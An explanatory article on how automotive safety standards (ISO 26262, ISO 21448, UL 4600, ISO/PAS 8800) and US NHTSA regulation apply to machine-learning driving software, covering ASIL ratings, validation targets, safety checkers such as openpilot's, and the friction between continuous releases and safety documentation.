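# Machine learning and automotive safety engineering: what happened when self-driving software met a regulated industry

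## How cars are made safe and how machine learning software is released

Automotive safety engineers look for the ways a vehicle could injure people, design against them, and document their evidence before the vehicle goes on sale. Machine learning produces software by fitting a mathematical model to many examples instead of having a programmer write the rules. Carmakers and technology companies brought the two together on public roads in the 2010s, when they began using neural networks (models with millions or billions of adjustable numbers, called weights) to interpret camera and radar data for cars that steer and brake on their own. Each field had its own established practices for deciding when a product is finished and what counts as proof that it works. In the United States, responsibility for regulating these cars' safety fell to the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA),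 the federal agency that sets vehicle safety standards, investigates defects and can order recalls.

The usual scale for how much a driving system leaves to the driver comes from SAE, a vehicle industry standards body, and NHTSA's *Third Amended Standing General Order 2021-01* (2025) explains it in plain language. A Level 1 system can steer or control speed, but not both at once. A Level 2 system does both, and the driver must stay fully and continuously engaged; Tesla's Autopilot is the best-known example. A Level 3 system does all the driving in some circumstances, but the human must be ready to take over on request. A Level 4 system, such as a Waymo robotaxi, drives with no human on standby, but only within its operational design domain, meaning the roads, weather, speeds and other conditions its makers built it for. A Level 5 system would drive without those limits. NHTSA calls Levels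 1 and 2 driver assistance and Levels 3 to 5 automated driving systems.

### Hazards, requirements and the V

ISO 26262 is the central standard for automotive safety engineers. It appeared in 2011 as the car industry's version of IEC 61508, an older and more general standard. It covers functional safety, which it defines as the "absence of unreasonable risk due to hazards caused by malfunctioning behavior" of electrical and electronic systems. This definition allows for some risk, since no car is free of it.

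Schildbach (2018) describes the procedure step by step in *On the Application of ISO 26262 in Control Design for Automated Vehicles*. Engineers first define the item, a function of the whole vehicle such as automatic emergency braking, by specifying what it does, what its limits are and what it connects to. They then carry out a hazard analysis and risk assessment. Using brainstorming and records of past failures, the team lists the ways the item could malfunction and, for each malfunction, the driving situations in which someone could get hurt. The team gives every dangerous combination of malfunction and situation a rating and a safety goal, which is a top-level requirement such as "the car must not brake hard without cause".

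The team then turns the safety goal into more detailed requirements. Functional requirements state, without naming a technology, how the car will meet the goal, for example by detecting a fault and warning the driver. Technical requirements assign those duties to particular sensors, computers and programs. Engineers build the hardware and write the code only after these requirements are set. They then test each unit against its own requirements, then the assembled system, and finally the vehicle against the safety goals. The process is drawn as a V, with design running down one side and testing up the other, so that each test is opposite the requirement it verifies.

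Reviewers independent of the project must also assess the work, and the standard requires more independence for more dangerous parts. Change control depends on the same records. Because each detail of the design links back to a safety goal, an engineer who wants to change a component can find the requirements, analyses and tests affected, and the team redoes those before releasing the change. *The DevSafeOps Dilemma* (Nouri, Cabrero-Daniel and colleagues, 2025), a literature review from two Swedish universities and Volvo Cars, calls this traceability essential for maintaining a system after modifications. By the end of development, the team also has a safety case, which the standard defines as an argument that the safety requirements are complete and that evidence from development satisfies them (Mohan, 2018, *Architecting Safe Automated Driving with Legacy Platforms*).

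### How a hazard gets its rating

The rating, called the automotive safety integrity level (ASIL), runs from A to D and determines how strictly engineers must develop everything that serves the safety goal. It depends on three judgements. Severity runs from S0 (no injuries) to S3 (life-threatening or fatal injuries). Exposure, the share of driving in which the situation comes up, runs from E0 (almost never) to E4 (very often). Controllability runs from C0 (controllable in general) to C3 (difficult or impossible to control). Electronic Design's *Understanding ISO 26262 ASILs* points out that controllability means control by the driver, not by the car's electronics.

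Schildbach adds the three numbers to find the level. A sum of 10 gives ASIL D, 9 gives C, 8 gives B and 7 gives A. Any lower sum, or a zero for any of the three numbers, gives "quality management" (QM), which means ordinary good engineering with no special safety measures. The sums match the standard's own lookup grid, which Jama Software's *What Is an Automotive Safety Integrity Level (ASIL)?* reproduces. Only one of the grid's 36 combinations leads to ASIL D.

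If a car's braking computer crashes just as a pedestrian steps into the road, the pedestrian may die, so severity is S3. City cars meet crossing pedestrians on almost every trip, so exposure is E4. If the car is a robotaxi with nobody at the wheel, controllability is C3, and the ratings add up to 3 + 4 + 3 = 10. A supervising driver could change the controllability rating.

| Assumption about the person at the wheel | Controllability | Sum | Rating |
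|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody there, or no realistic chance to react | C3 | 10 | ASIL D |
| Most drivers would brake in time | C2 | 9 | ASIL C |
| Nearly all drivers would brake in time | C1 | 8 | ASIL B |

The same fault in the same computer is rated one or two levels lower because the analysts believe that a person is watching the road and will act. If that belief is wrong, the carmaker has developed the part to too low a standard, and the rating calculation will not show the mistake.

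*Estimating the Brittleness of AI* (2020) lists an air bag that fires without a crash, and some kinds of unwanted braking or self-steering, at ASIL D, a failed rear-view camera at ASIL B, and the loss of both rear lights at ASIL A. Ratings rise with automation because drivers can help less. Schildbach expects controllability to be rated C3 as a rule from Level 3 upwards, because the occupant may be blind or may never have learned to drive. ISO 26262 was also written mostly for functions that can switch themselves off when a fault appears and leave the driver with an ordinary car. A robotaxi at speed cannot do this, so its driving system has to keep working through the fault at least until the car has stopped somewhere safe.

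The lookup is mechanical, but experts have to judge its three inputs. For *SAFARI* (2026), Wu, Wang and colleagues collected 3,000 industrial hazard analyses, all about drivetrains producing unintended force, and had two functional-safety engineers review each one. The two agreed on about 90 percent of the annotations, and a senior colleague settled the rest. That is decent agreement, though it followed a calibration phase and covered a single type of malfunction. When the researchers gave the task to nine language models, misjudged controllability was a major source of wrong ratings. SAE's *Considerations for ISO 26262 ASIL Hazard Classification* (2023) gives example ratings for steering, braking and other motion control, which should reduce disagreement in those areas.

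### When nothing is broken

ISO 26262 covers hazards caused by malfunctions in electrical or electronic systems. ISO 21448, the standard for safety of the intended functionality (SOTIF), covers hazards that occur without a malfunction, such as when the camera and software are both working but the software classifies a pedestrian as a shadow.

SOTIF analysts reuse the severity, exposure and controllability classes and add acceptance criteria, which say how often a dangerous behaviour may happen. *STEAM & MoSAFE* (2023) puts this in terms of conditional probability. The chance of a dangerous event is the chance of meeting the triggering situation, multiplied by the chance that the car misbehaves once it is in that situation:

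P(event) = P(situation) × P(misbehaviour | situation)

Suppose, for illustration, that a pedestrian steps out in front of the car once every 10,000 kilometres, and the company will accept one failure to brake every 10 million kilometres. The software may then miss at most one such pedestrian in a thousand. The engineer can test against that limit, provided the estimate of how often pedestrians step out is right and the test pedestrians resemble real ones.

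Numbers of this kind suit hardware. For a component at ASIL D, Schildbach reports a target of no more than 10 dangerous random faults in a billion hours. Software does not wear out; its errors come from a mistaken specification or a coding slip, and every copy contains them. Having two teams write the program separately is of limited help, since experiments have shown that independent teams tend to make the same mistakes. It is also impossible to test a large program exhaustively. Safety engineers therefore base their confidence in software mainly on how it was developed, and testing afterwards does not make up for a poor process.

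The "proven in use" argument is an exception for components with a long record in the field. At ASIL D, it requires fewer than one incident in a billion hours. A fleet of 1,000 cars driving day and night would need about 114 years to collect a billion hours. Strictly, nobody may change the system during such a statistical test, because hours driven on the old version are evidence only about that version.

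### How learned driving software reaches the road

A team that trains a neural network for self-driving cars repeats a cycle of steps. Its cars record what their sensors pick up and what happened next. People or other programs label what the recordings show, such as a cyclist or a plastic bag. Engineers then train the network using a program that repeatedly compares the network's outputs with the right answers and adjusts the weights slightly to reduce the error. They score the network on held-out data, which are recordings not used in training, because a network can do well on examples it has in effect memorised. They also run it in simulation, on replayed and invented trips, and count the collisions.

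If the new version performs better than the old one, the company installs it on a few cars, often with staff aboard, then on more, and then on the whole fleet through a wireless (over-the-air) update. Engineers monitor the fleet for unusual events, add the instructive ones to the training data, and start again. Software companies call this DevOps, because it joins development and operations, or MLOps when it involves machine learning. Nouri and colleagues explain that learned driving software needs this process because road conditions vary endlessly and change over time, so a network meets situations that its training data did not contain.

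One round of retraining can change the car's behaviour everywhere at once. One reason is that a neural network has no separate section for each kind of object. A conventional program may have a section for traffic cones, which an engineer can edit and then show that the rest is unchanged. In a neural network, the weights that matter for cones also matter for barriers, bollards and children in orange jackets, so training on more cones affects how the network handles all of them. The side effects are usually harmless or even helpful, but sometimes a behaviour that worked in the earlier version fails in the new one, which engineers call a regression.

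A new version of the software can score higher on average while getting worse in rare situations. Suppose a test set has 100,000 scenes, and 100 of them show a person in a wheelchair. The old version handles 99.0 percent of all scenes correctly, including 98 of the wheelchair scenes. The new version handles 99.2 percent of all scenes correctly, but only 60 of the wheelchair scenes. A team that looks only at the overall score will ship the new version. To catch such regressions, teams usually keep a library of past failures and rare cases, and score each new version on it separately before release. This only protects against regressions in situations that someone thought to include.

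The second reason is that cars running the same software can all acquire the same new fault overnight, whereas human drivers have different bad habits and don't all pick up a new one at once. NHTSA's public list of investigations includes an example of how quickly an update can reach a whole fleet. When Waymo filed a recall in December 2025 over robotaxis that drove past stopped school buses, it had finished updating every affected vehicle three weeks earlier, on 17 November. Ford's September 2024 recall for rear-view cameras that froze in certain Maverick pickups also called for a software update, but dealers had to install it, and no federal law requires owners to bring their cars in.

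So there is a safety argument for the fast cycle. Where a company can find a fault and correct it in every car within days, a slow and careful release process leaves people exposed to known faults for longer. Nouri and colleagues take this argument seriously, and they observe that DevOps prescribes no particular speed, only continuous improvement. But they also found 11 clusters of unsolved or partly solved problems in fitting safety work into the loop. The central problem is that safety engineers justify software by the process in the V, which leads from goals to requirements to code, and a trained network has no readable requirements between the goal and the weights. The machine learning team justifies the network by test results, which safety engineers regard as insufficient on their own. Standards committees have since tried to solve this problem with new documents for learned software,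 including ISO/PAS 8800.

### What US law asks for, and when

None of these ISO standards is law in the United States, so a company may sell cars there without following ISO 26262. Schildbach writes that the standards have indirect legal weight, in Europe as well, through product liability suits, where a manufacturer is in a stronger position if it can show that its work met or exceeded the industry's best practice.

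Car manufacturers in the United States must follow the Federal Motor Vehicle Safety Standards. NHTSA's *Requirements for Manufacturers of Motor Vehicles and Motor Vehicle Equipment* (2026) explains that the country has no type approval, the system in which an authority examines a model before sale. Instead, the manufacturer certifies that the vehicle complies, and the law requires "reasonable care" in doing so. NHTSA checks compliance afterwards. According to *NHTSA's OVSC Mission*, a description of its compliance office, the agency buys new cars from ordinary dealers each year and pays independent laboratories to test them.

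The federal standards cover equipment such as brakes, lamps, mirrors and seat belts, but contain no general test of how well a car drives itself. In a July 2026 interview in Claims Journal's *US Takes Aim at Autonomous Car Mishaps in Safety Rulemaking Push*, NHTSA's head, Jonathan Morrison, described plans to define "behavioral competencies" for automated vehicles, with tests to measure them, and to finish before the end of President Trump's term. The first step was to ask the public and the industry for comments. Even for automatic emergency braking, a much older technology, NHTSA moved to give carmakers two more years to comply with its mandate, according to the 2026 press release *Trump's Transportation Department Extends Automatic Emergency Braking Mandate by Two Years*.

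Because driving software doesn't have to pass a driving test before sale, most of the agency's power over it comes from the law on defects. A car can meet every federal standard and still have a safety defect, which the law defines as an unreasonable risk of a crash, or of death or injury in one. NHTSA's *Risk-Based Processes for Safety Defect Analysis and Management of Recalls* (2020) describes how its Office of Defects Investigation looks for defects. Staff read complaints from the public, more than 6,000 a month at the time, along with the death, injury and warranty figures that manufacturers must submit. They rank a suspected problem by how bad the outcome would be, whether the driver would get any warning, and how often it happens. If the risk looks high enough, the office opens a preliminary evaluation and writes to the manufacturer for technical data.

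A few reports can be enough to open such an evaluation, as in November 2026, when the office opened one after five reports of child-seat clips breaking into small pieces. If questions remain, the case moves to an engineering analysis, which includes laboratory tests, crash inspections and sometimes letters to rival manufacturers for comparison. In March 2026 NHTSA took this step in its inquiry into how more than 3 million Teslas handle poor visibility (Marquette, 2026, *NHTSA expands probe of Tesla’s ‘full self-driving’ mode*).

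Most cases end in a recall that the manufacturer files itself. A recall is a legal process in which the manufacturer declares a safety defect and fixes it free of charge. The fix may be only a software update, and the car need not go to a workshop. The manufacturer must report the defect to NHTSA within five working days after it knew, or should have known, about it, and must notify owners within 60 days of that report. If the manufacturer refuses to recall, NHTSA can convene a panel, send a formal recall request and finally order the recall, which the courts can enforce. These steps are seldom needed. In 2019 the agency oversaw 966 recalls and opened only 37 new investigations, because manufacturers often recalled after informal talks.

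When complaints continue after the repair, the office can open a recall query to check whether the remedy worked. It opened one for Ford's frozen cameras in October 2026 and another for Waymo's school bus update two weeks later. *NHTSA's Resources Related to Investigations and Recalls* gives targets of eight months for a preliminary evaluation, 18 for an engineering analysis and eight for a recall query. A case that uses the full time for the first two stages lasts 26 months. By then, a company that updates its software every few weeks will have replaced the version under investigation many times.

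The five-day rule also relies on companies to report against their own interest, and people have died when established companies broke it. Takata, for decades a major supplier to the world's carmakers, made air bag inflators that could burst and throw metal into the cabin. NHTSA's consent order with the company records that it failed to notify the agency of a defect within the required period. The same short list of enforcement actions includes the carmakers Hyundai and Kia, for late recalls and inaccurate reporting, and FCA US, the American arm of Fiat Chrysler, for failing to repair defective vehicles in a reasonable time. *Safety Culture*, a chapter of the handbook *Automotive System Safety*, takes from ISO 26262 the principle that safety comes before cost and schedule. The car industry has not always followed that principle, and neither it nor the software companies should be judged by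 the other's habits.

For automated driving, NHTSA also requires crash reports that do not depend on a company concluding that it has a defect. The Standing General Order of 2021, which the agency has amended three times, requires named companies to report crashes in which a Level 2 or automated driving system was on at any time in the 30 seconds before impact or during the crash. They have five days to report a crash in which someone died or went to hospital, an air bag opened, or a vehicle hit a pedestrian, cyclist or other vulnerable road user. For automated driving systems, the five-day deadline also applies if a vehicle was towed, and most lesser crashes with property damage go into a monthly report. Companies must report on the basis of an allegation, without waiting to verify the facts. Fines can reach $27,874 a day for each violation.

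In *Agency Information Collection Activities* (2026), a notice on renewing the order, NHTSA counts 106 companies under the order and expects about 3,700 Level 2 crash reports and 5,400 automated driving reports a year. The order doesn't cover near misses or mileage, so these reports alone can't show whether one company's cars crash more often per mile than another's. NHTSA declined several commenters' requests to change what companies must report. It describes the order as an early-warning mechanism for finding defects and says it can demand mileage figures once it has opened an investigation.

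## Adapting the safety standards to learned software

ISO 26262 was designed for hand-written programs, and the current edition, from 2018, still does not mention deep neural networks, the many-layered networks that interpret camera images. Neither does the SOTIF standard, according to *Towards a Systematic Risk Assessment of Deep Neural Network Limitations* (2026). Radlak, Szczepankiewicz and colleagues point out in *Organization of machine learning based product development as per ISO 26262* (2020) that IEC 61508, the parent standard of ISO 26262, explicitly recommends against AI algorithms. Carmakers used the networks anyway because nobody could write a conventional program that recognised pedestrians well enough.

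### Why a neural network fits ISO 26262 badly

ISO 26262 assumes that engineers can write down everything a component must do for safety before they build it. They can do this for a brake controller by stating how much pressure it must apply and how quickly. Salay, Queiroz and Czarnecki (2017), in *An Analysis of ISO 26262*, ask how one would specify pedestrian recognition. Rules capture part of it. For example, the software can discard anything taller than nine feet. But people learn such categories largely from examples, and so does a network. Its training set takes the place of the specification, but is a poor substitute. A specification covers every possible input, whereas the training set covers only the scenes that somebody happened to record, and dangerous scenes are often the rarest.

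Reviewers also need logic they can read. In a walkthrough, a programmer takes colleagues through the code step by step while they look for mistakes. With a neural network, they would have only a few million numbers to look at. Salay and Czarnecki (2018), in *Using Machine Learning Safely in Automotive Software*, remark that anybody could spot bad logic in a pedestrian detector, even without a specification, since everybody is an expert on pedestrians. Reviewers could do this only if the detector's logic were in a form they could understand.

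Coverage measures also lose most of their meaning for learned software. Testers of ordinary code record what share of its statements and branches their tests have run, because an untested branch may contain a bug. A typical image network performs the same multiplications and additions on every picture. A single photograph of an empty car park therefore runs nearly all of its code and gives a coverage score near 100 percent, but the tester learns nothing about how the network handles cyclists at night. Salay and colleagues suggest measuring how much of the specified range of scenes the training and test sets contain instead.

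Faults can also come from the data. If labellers have marked people in wheelchairs as bicycles, the network will learn that error, even if every line of the program that runs it is correct. Correcting the labels means retraining, and retraining can produce a network with a different internal structure, even from the same data, so an assessor cannot assume that parts of the last assessment still apply. Radlak and colleagues cite a catalogue of 1,470 hazards for computer vision, all of which a thorough test set would have to cover. They complain that academic researchers mostly compete on a single average-precision score.

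Salay and colleagues reviewed Part 6, the software volume of the standard's 2011 edition. They counted 75 techniques, 34 of which applied to single units of code, and sorted those 34 by whether they made sense for a trained model. Some worked unchanged, mostly tests that check only a unit's inputs and outputs. Fault injection worked too, since an engineer can cut links in a network or alter weights at random. Others, such as the walkthrough, needed adapting. About 40 percent did not apply. One example is the rule against using one variable name for two purposes, which has no counterpart in a network. The highly recommended techniques that carried over were mostly for the lower ASILs, so they helped least with the most dangerous functions. Radlak and colleagues object that the count does not measure how well the remaining techniques catch the failures that networks have.

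A year later Salay and Czarnecki, now counting 83 methods, separated the effect of the missing specification from the effect of the unreadable model. For each ASIL *a* they calculated a score:

S(a) = Σ C(m) × R(m, a) / Σ R(m, a)

C(m) is 1 if method *m* still works and 0 if it doesn't, and R is 2 for a highly recommended method and 1 for a recommended one. If a list held two highly recommended methods and one recommended method, and only the last still worked, the score would be 1/5, or 20 percent. Averaged over the four ASILs, the results were:

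| Condition | Verification methods still usable | Testing methods still usable |
|---|---|---|
| No specification, readable model | 50% | 52% |
| Full specification, unreadable model | 26% | 97% |

A pedestrian detector has both problems at once, so the lower figure in each column is the most it can hope for.

Salay and colleagues recommended conventional code wherever engineers can fully specify a function, and networks elsewhere, with partial specifications and explicit requirements on the data. For high ASILs, they thought better training data alone would probably never lower the error rate enough, so the rest of the system would have to tolerate the network's mistakes. They also advised against using one network for the whole job from camera to steering wheel, because such a system has no stable parts to assess. These recommendations come from two analyses on paper, without tests in a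 car, but most of the later repairs take a similar approach.

### SOTIF: hunting for the situations nobody thought of

ISO issued a first SOTIF document in 2019, for Level 1 and Level 2 systems, and the full standard in 2022. Analysts using it look for harmful combinations of a design weakness and a triggering condition, which is a circumstance on the road that exposes the weakness. For example, a camera may perform poorly in low contrast, such as when the sun is low behind a pedestrian in dark clothes. Once the team has identified the combination, it can add a sensor, retrain the network, or prohibit the system from operating in that light.

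The standard sorts all driving situations into four areas, according to whether they are hazardous and whether the engineers know about them.

| | Known | Unknown |
|---|---|---|
| Hazardous | The low sun that the team has reproduced on a test track | A trigger nobody has met or imagined |
| Not hazardous | Ordinary traffic, tested and handled | Odd scenes that the car would handle if it met them |

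Before release, the manufacturer has to shrink both the known and unknown hazardous areas until the remaining risk is acceptable. The team can test known hazards directly. It has to search for unknown ones by driving a great deal and varying scenes in simulation, then use how few it finds to argue that the risk is low enough. That argument rests on a validation target, such as no dangerous behaviour in a set number of test hours or kilometres.

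Such a target can reach tens of millions of kilometres. If dangerous failures happen at random, at an average rate of λ per kilometre, the chance of driving *d* kilometres without one is e^(−λd). To be 95 percent confident that the true rate is below λ, the team must drive without a failure until this chance has fallen to 5 percent, which happens when λd is about 3. If the company accepts one failure to brake in 10 million kilometres, it needs about 30 million kilometres without one. A hundred test cars each covering 500 kilometres a day would take 600 days, and strictly speaking the count restarts at zero when the network is retrained. The engineers must also redraw the four areas, because a fix that makes the low-sun scene harmless may make another scene hazardous.

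The standard does not specify how much risk is acceptable. Companies may use the criterion of a "positive risk balance", meaning fewer crashes on average than human drivers cause. According to a 2025 review by Nouri and colleagues, the safety researchers Koopman and Widen object that an average can improve while risk shifts onto other road users. Others have asked how many fewer crashes there should be, and compared with which drivers, since a sober, middle-aged driver in a new car is much harder to beat than the average driver.

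Salay and Czarnecki noticed another gap in the SOTIF draft available in 2018. It worked at the level of the vehicle and had no counterpart to Part 6, so the people training the network had a target but no guidance on how to reach it.

### UL 4600: make the argument

The American standards organisation UL published UL 4600 in April 2020. The standard covers vehicles that drive without supervision and grew from a draft by Philip Koopman and colleagues. It sets out what a company's safety case must address, but does not prescribe a technology, performance thresholds or a pass mark. It also lists problems specific to neural networks, such as inputs that an attacker has altered to fool them, and companies must take these into account when justifying their safety claims.

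A safety case for a driverless shuttle on a university campus might start with the claim that the shuttle will hit pedestrians no more often than a stated rate. That claim depends on three others: the sensors detect people in time, the network recognises them, and the brakes stop the vehicle. To support the second, the developers present test results and answer obvious objections, such as whether the test set included people with umbrellas and whether the recordings came from a place with as many skateboards as the campus. Someone outside the project then reads the whole case and looks for flaws.

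Companies can check whether such an argument still holds after release by tracking metrics tied to its claims, which safety engineers call safety performance indicators. If the argument relies on the network missing fewer than one pedestrian in a thousand at 30 metres, the company measures the miss rate in the field. If the rate rises above that threshold, the claim has failed, and the engineers know which part of the argument depended on it, perhaps before anybody has been hurt.

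A safety case suits learned software better than a list of coding rules does, because its argument can use any kind of evidence. But two companies can both follow UL 4600 and accept quite different risks, so a lot depends on who reads the case and whether that person can stop the launch.

### ISO/PAS 8800: requirements for data

In December 2024 ISO published ISO/PAS 8800, *Road vehicles — Safety and artificial intelligence*. ISO uses a PAS, or publicly available specification, to release guidance before a full standard is ready. This one covers safety-related systems that use AI in series-production vehicles, and concentrates on machine learning.

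ISO/PAS 8800 divides the work with the older standards. In *AI Safety Assurance in Electric Vehicles* (2025), a case study on estimating how much charge a battery has left, the trained model falls under ISO/PAS 8800, while an ordinary program that prepares the model's inputs stays under ISO 26262, even though both belong to the same AI system. *The Necessity of a Holistic Safety Evaluation Framework for AI-Based Automation Features* (2026) lists several sources for the team's AI safety requirements, including the safety requirements handed down by the vehicle engineers, a definition of the inputs the model will meet, and weaknesses found in operation.

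The largest change concerns data. The document gives a dataset a life cycle much like the one ISO 26262 gives a component: safety analysis, requirements, design, implementation, verification, validation and maintenance. For a pedestrian detector, engineers doing the safety analysis might look for gaps in the images that could cause a death, and find that hardly any show wheelchair users after dark. A requirement then specifies how many such images the dataset must contain. Verification checks that the labels are right, validation checks that the images resemble the roads where the car will drive, and maintenance adds things that are new to those roads, such as a new type of scooter. Another chapter covers retraining the model, then validating, approving and deploying it again. The committee thus accepted that the model will change after sale, and included the release cycle of machine learning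 teams in a safety document.

ISO/PAS 8800 does not explain how a neural network can reach an ASIL. If braking for pedestrians is rated ASIL D, ISO 26262 lists what programmers must do to reach that level with ordinary code. *Safety Integrity of Machine Learning in Automotive Software* (2025), a paper from Volkswagen's software company, CARIAD, criticizes ISO/PAS 8800 for having no equivalent for a trained model. CARIAD proposes adding three phases to the life cycle (preparing data, training the model and deploying it) and grading test methods by how effectively they secure properties such as robustness. A team that uses more effective methods may claim a higher ASIL. Volkswagen teams already work this way, and two of their developers praise the scheme. But CARIAD gives no figures showing that networks with higher grades fail less often on the road. Without such figures, the grade measures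 effort, as it does for hand-written code.

*Safety integrity framework for automated driving* (2025) points out that ISO/PAS 8800 assumes someone has already converted the acceptable risk for the whole car into an error rate for the network, and that nobody has done this for Level 3 systems. The conversion is hard because errors come in clusters. Suppose a detector misses a pedestrian in 1 percent of camera frames, and the car fails to brake only after 20 misses in a row. If the misses were independent, the chance of 20 in a row would be 0.01 to the twentieth power, which is effectively zero. But the error rate per frame would also be 1 percent if the network missed 1 percent of pedestrians in every frame because of their clothing or posture, and then the car would fail to brake for one pedestrian in a hundred.

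The document also contains little about the newest software in cars. *I'm Sorry Driver, I'm Afraid I Can't Do That* (2026), a study of large language models in vehicles, finds in it only a few short sections on value alignment (getting a model to act as people intend). The study describes the remedies in ISO/PAS 8800 and ISO 21448 as incomplete for such models.

### Where the revisions stand in late 2026

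The second edition of ISO 26262 is still in force. ISO last confirmed its software volume, *Road vehicles — Functional safety — Part 6* (2018), in 2024. UL Solutions' *What to Expect with Version 3 of ISO 26262* (2024) reported that preparations for a third edition began in autumn 2023. It listed artificial intelligence among the topics to cover and did not expect publication before 2027. That forecast has held up, since the draft of *Road vehicles — Functional safety — Part 8* (2026), which covers supporting processes such as change management, went out to a twelve-week ballot on 14 October 2026, and national standards bodies have until early January 2027 to vote.

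The draft still does not address how well a system performs when nothing is broken. It also exempts systems that are already on sale or under development when the third edition comes out. Carmakers take years to develop a model, so many of the cars that go on sale around 2030 may not have been developed under the new edition.

ISO marked ISO/PAS 8800 for revision in February 2026, a little over a year after publishing it, having abandoned two preliminary projects. In October it registered a vocabulary as the first part of a planned ISO 8800 series. A second part will hold general requirements, and later parts will cover particular AI methods in more detail. Work began in June on two supporting reports, one on methods and metrics for evaluating AI safety in vehicles and one on applying ISO/PAS 8800 to particular uses.

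China wants numerical failure targets, which these documents lack. *China bringt ersten internationalen Standard für KI-Sicherheit im Automobilbereich auf den Weg* (2026), a September report by the Chinese state broadcaster CRI, announced a new international standard under joint Chinese and American leadership. Li Bo of the Chinese automotive standards institute said that an automated driving system may fail at most once in 10,000 operating hours, and that the standard would divide this allowance among the AI subsystems. The ASIL D target for random hardware faults, 10 per billion hours, is ten thousand times stricter. The two figures measure different things, since many failures of a driving system injure nobody, but the gap gives an idea of how far learned driving is from what safety engineers expect of a brake controller.

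### A small checker around a large network

While the committees worked, engineers could restrict what the network did instead of proving it safe. The network outputs a steering angle or a braking force, and a conventional program checks that value against fixed limits, then passes it on, reduces it or blocks it. The program is short enough for people to read and test thoroughly. Salay and colleagues called the permitted range a "safety envelope".

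ISO 26262's rules for ASIL decomposition let engineers split an ASIL D requirement between two independent components developed to ASIL B, or assign all of ASIL D to one and leave the other at ordinary quality management. *Taming Silent Failures* (2025) proposes pairing a neural network with a monitor that a tool generates from a formal specification, and with a verified way of bringing the car to a safe state. The monitor might be verified to ASIL B, for example. For an ASIL D requirement, the network would then have to meet ASIL B too, and ISO/PAS 8800 does not explain how to show that it does. The network can stay at ordinary quality management only if the monitor meets ASIL D by itself. Nouri and colleagues stress in their review that the two must also share no cause of failure. The network and monitor therefore cannot share a power supply or processor unless engineers can show that a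 fault in one will not spread to the other.

The American start-up comma.ai built a checker of this kind into a product for ordinary cars. In 2016 its founder, George Hotz, announced the comma one, an add-on kit that would steer, accelerate and brake. That October NHTSA wrote to the company demanding information about the kit and its safety. Hotz cancelled the product within about a day, saying he would rather build technology than deal with regulators and lawyers. A few weeks later comma.ai published its driving software, openpilot, for anyone to download and install at their own risk.

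In openpilot, a neural network reads the camera and plans the car's path, and the driver must supervise at all times. The network's commands reach the car through a separate microcontroller running a much smaller C program, which has its own tests and published code. This program enforces two main rules. The driver can always take back control at once by pressing the brake pedal or the cancel button, and the car may not change its path faster than the driver can react, so the program caps steering and acceleration. Anyone can retrain the network without changing these rules, which solves much of the problem of frequent releases because the most carefully tested code changes least.

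But the checker receives only the network's commands and the driver's pedal inputs, so it has no data about the road ahead. If the network fails to detect a stationary lorry and commands a steady 100 kilometres an hour, the checker allows the command because it is well within the limits. It also allows gentle steering errors. A sideways acceleration of half a metre per second squared, which a passenger might hardly notice, moves the car one metre in two seconds and more than two metres in three, far enough to put it in the next lane.

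The limits can also cause harm. If the checker caps braking at 3.5 metres per second squared, so that a false alarm cannot cause a violent stop on a motorway, a car travelling at 30 metres per second (108 kilometres an hour) needs about 129 metres to stop (speed squared, divided by twice the deceleration). With hard braking at 8 metres per second squared, it would need about 56 metres. The cap therefore protects the driver behind at the risk of hitting a pedestrian in front, and no single limit is safe for both.

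So the checker in openpilot depends on the driver paying attention. It gives the driver time to react, but the driver has to notice the lorry. A robotaxi has no driver to do this, and its checker would need its own sensors and recogniser, which brings back the problem the checker was supposed to avoid. Salay and colleagues suggested using several recognisers with different models and training sets, and treating disagreement between them as a warning. This helps only where the recognisers fail differently, and glare may hide a pedestrian from all of them.

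### What slows the engineers down

For *An Industrial Experience Report about Challenges from Continuous Monitoring, Improvement, and Deployment*, Nouri, Berger and Törner (2022) interviewed eight industry practitioners about what happens when a car company tries to release driving software continuously. The interviewees included a solution architect, a product owner and a verification engineer. Each interview lasted about an hour, and the researchers compared the answers with standards and regulations. The sample was small and came from the researchers' own network, and two of the three researchers were at Volvo Cars, but the practitioners' complaints are specific enough to be useful.

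The interviews and documents revealed nine difficulties, most of which begin when someone wants to make a change. The team must first work out what the change affects. A hazard analysis takes several weeks to months, and even a slight change to the speed range can require a revised one. A higher top speed also requires the car to detect objects further ahead, which the installed sensors may not be able to do, and sensors can't be replaced by a wireless update. A security fix can violate a safety requirement. The safety argument is often written in ordinary prose, with its evidence scattered over several software tools, and someone has to find and correct every passage that is no longer true.

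Companies respond by saving up changes and analysing them in one batch. This saves work but delays both the fixes and the field data that developers need for the next round.

For the 2025 review, Nouri and colleagues searched three research databases and Google Scholar for work that combined automated driving, the safety standards and continuous release. The first author screened the results, and the second checked everything included and a sample of what was left out. They drew on 319 studies, the oldest from 2015, and also read the voluntary safety reports that companies publish at NHTSA's invitation; 28 companies had a report or a safety page. Seven of the review's 11 groups of obstacles closely match those from the interviews. The other four are safety staff who work apart from the developers, outside certifiers who come in at the end, safety tools that lag behind programming tools, and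 monitoring cars in operation.

Munk and Schweizer, two practitioners cited in the review, estimate that updating the safety case for one bug fix can take up to two weeks, and longer for a new feature. By contrast, the robotaxi developer AutoX says simulation and test benches let it update its software within two days. Kodiak, which develops self-driving trucks, tests its latest version against the current stable one each week and switches if the new one is significantly safer. Both accounts come from the companies themselves and describe testing. Nouri and colleagues found that the voluntary reports contained little about requirements or hazard analysis, which the interviewees found the slowest part of the work.

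One remedy in the review addresses the paperwork. A company can divide its safety case into modules and specify in a contract what each module guarantees to the others. If a module still meets its contract after a change, the rest of the case remains valid. This works well for a brake controller, but a neural network's guarantees are statistical, so the team has to test whether the network still meets them after each retraining. Another remedy is shadow mode, in which the new version runs in real cars but its decisions are not carried out, so that engineers can compare them with the old version's. Shadow mode can reveal a regression before anyone is at risk, but it can't show how other drivers would have reacted to the new version's choices.

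Nouri and colleagues found no study that disputed the obstacles or remedies described in another. In a field with so many unsolved problems, that probably means people have proposed more remedies than they have tried. They call for more research on how well the remedies work.

### Too slow, or still worth having

The case against the standards is that they adapt too slowly. Salay and colleagues described the mismatch between ISO 26262 and machine learning in 2017. ISO/PAS 8800 came out more than seven years later, without the ASIL guidance that CARIAD and others wanted. The third edition of ISO 26262 will appear in 2027 at the earliest and will exempt cars already in development. Known faults can also remain in cars on the road for weeks while engineers update the documentation.

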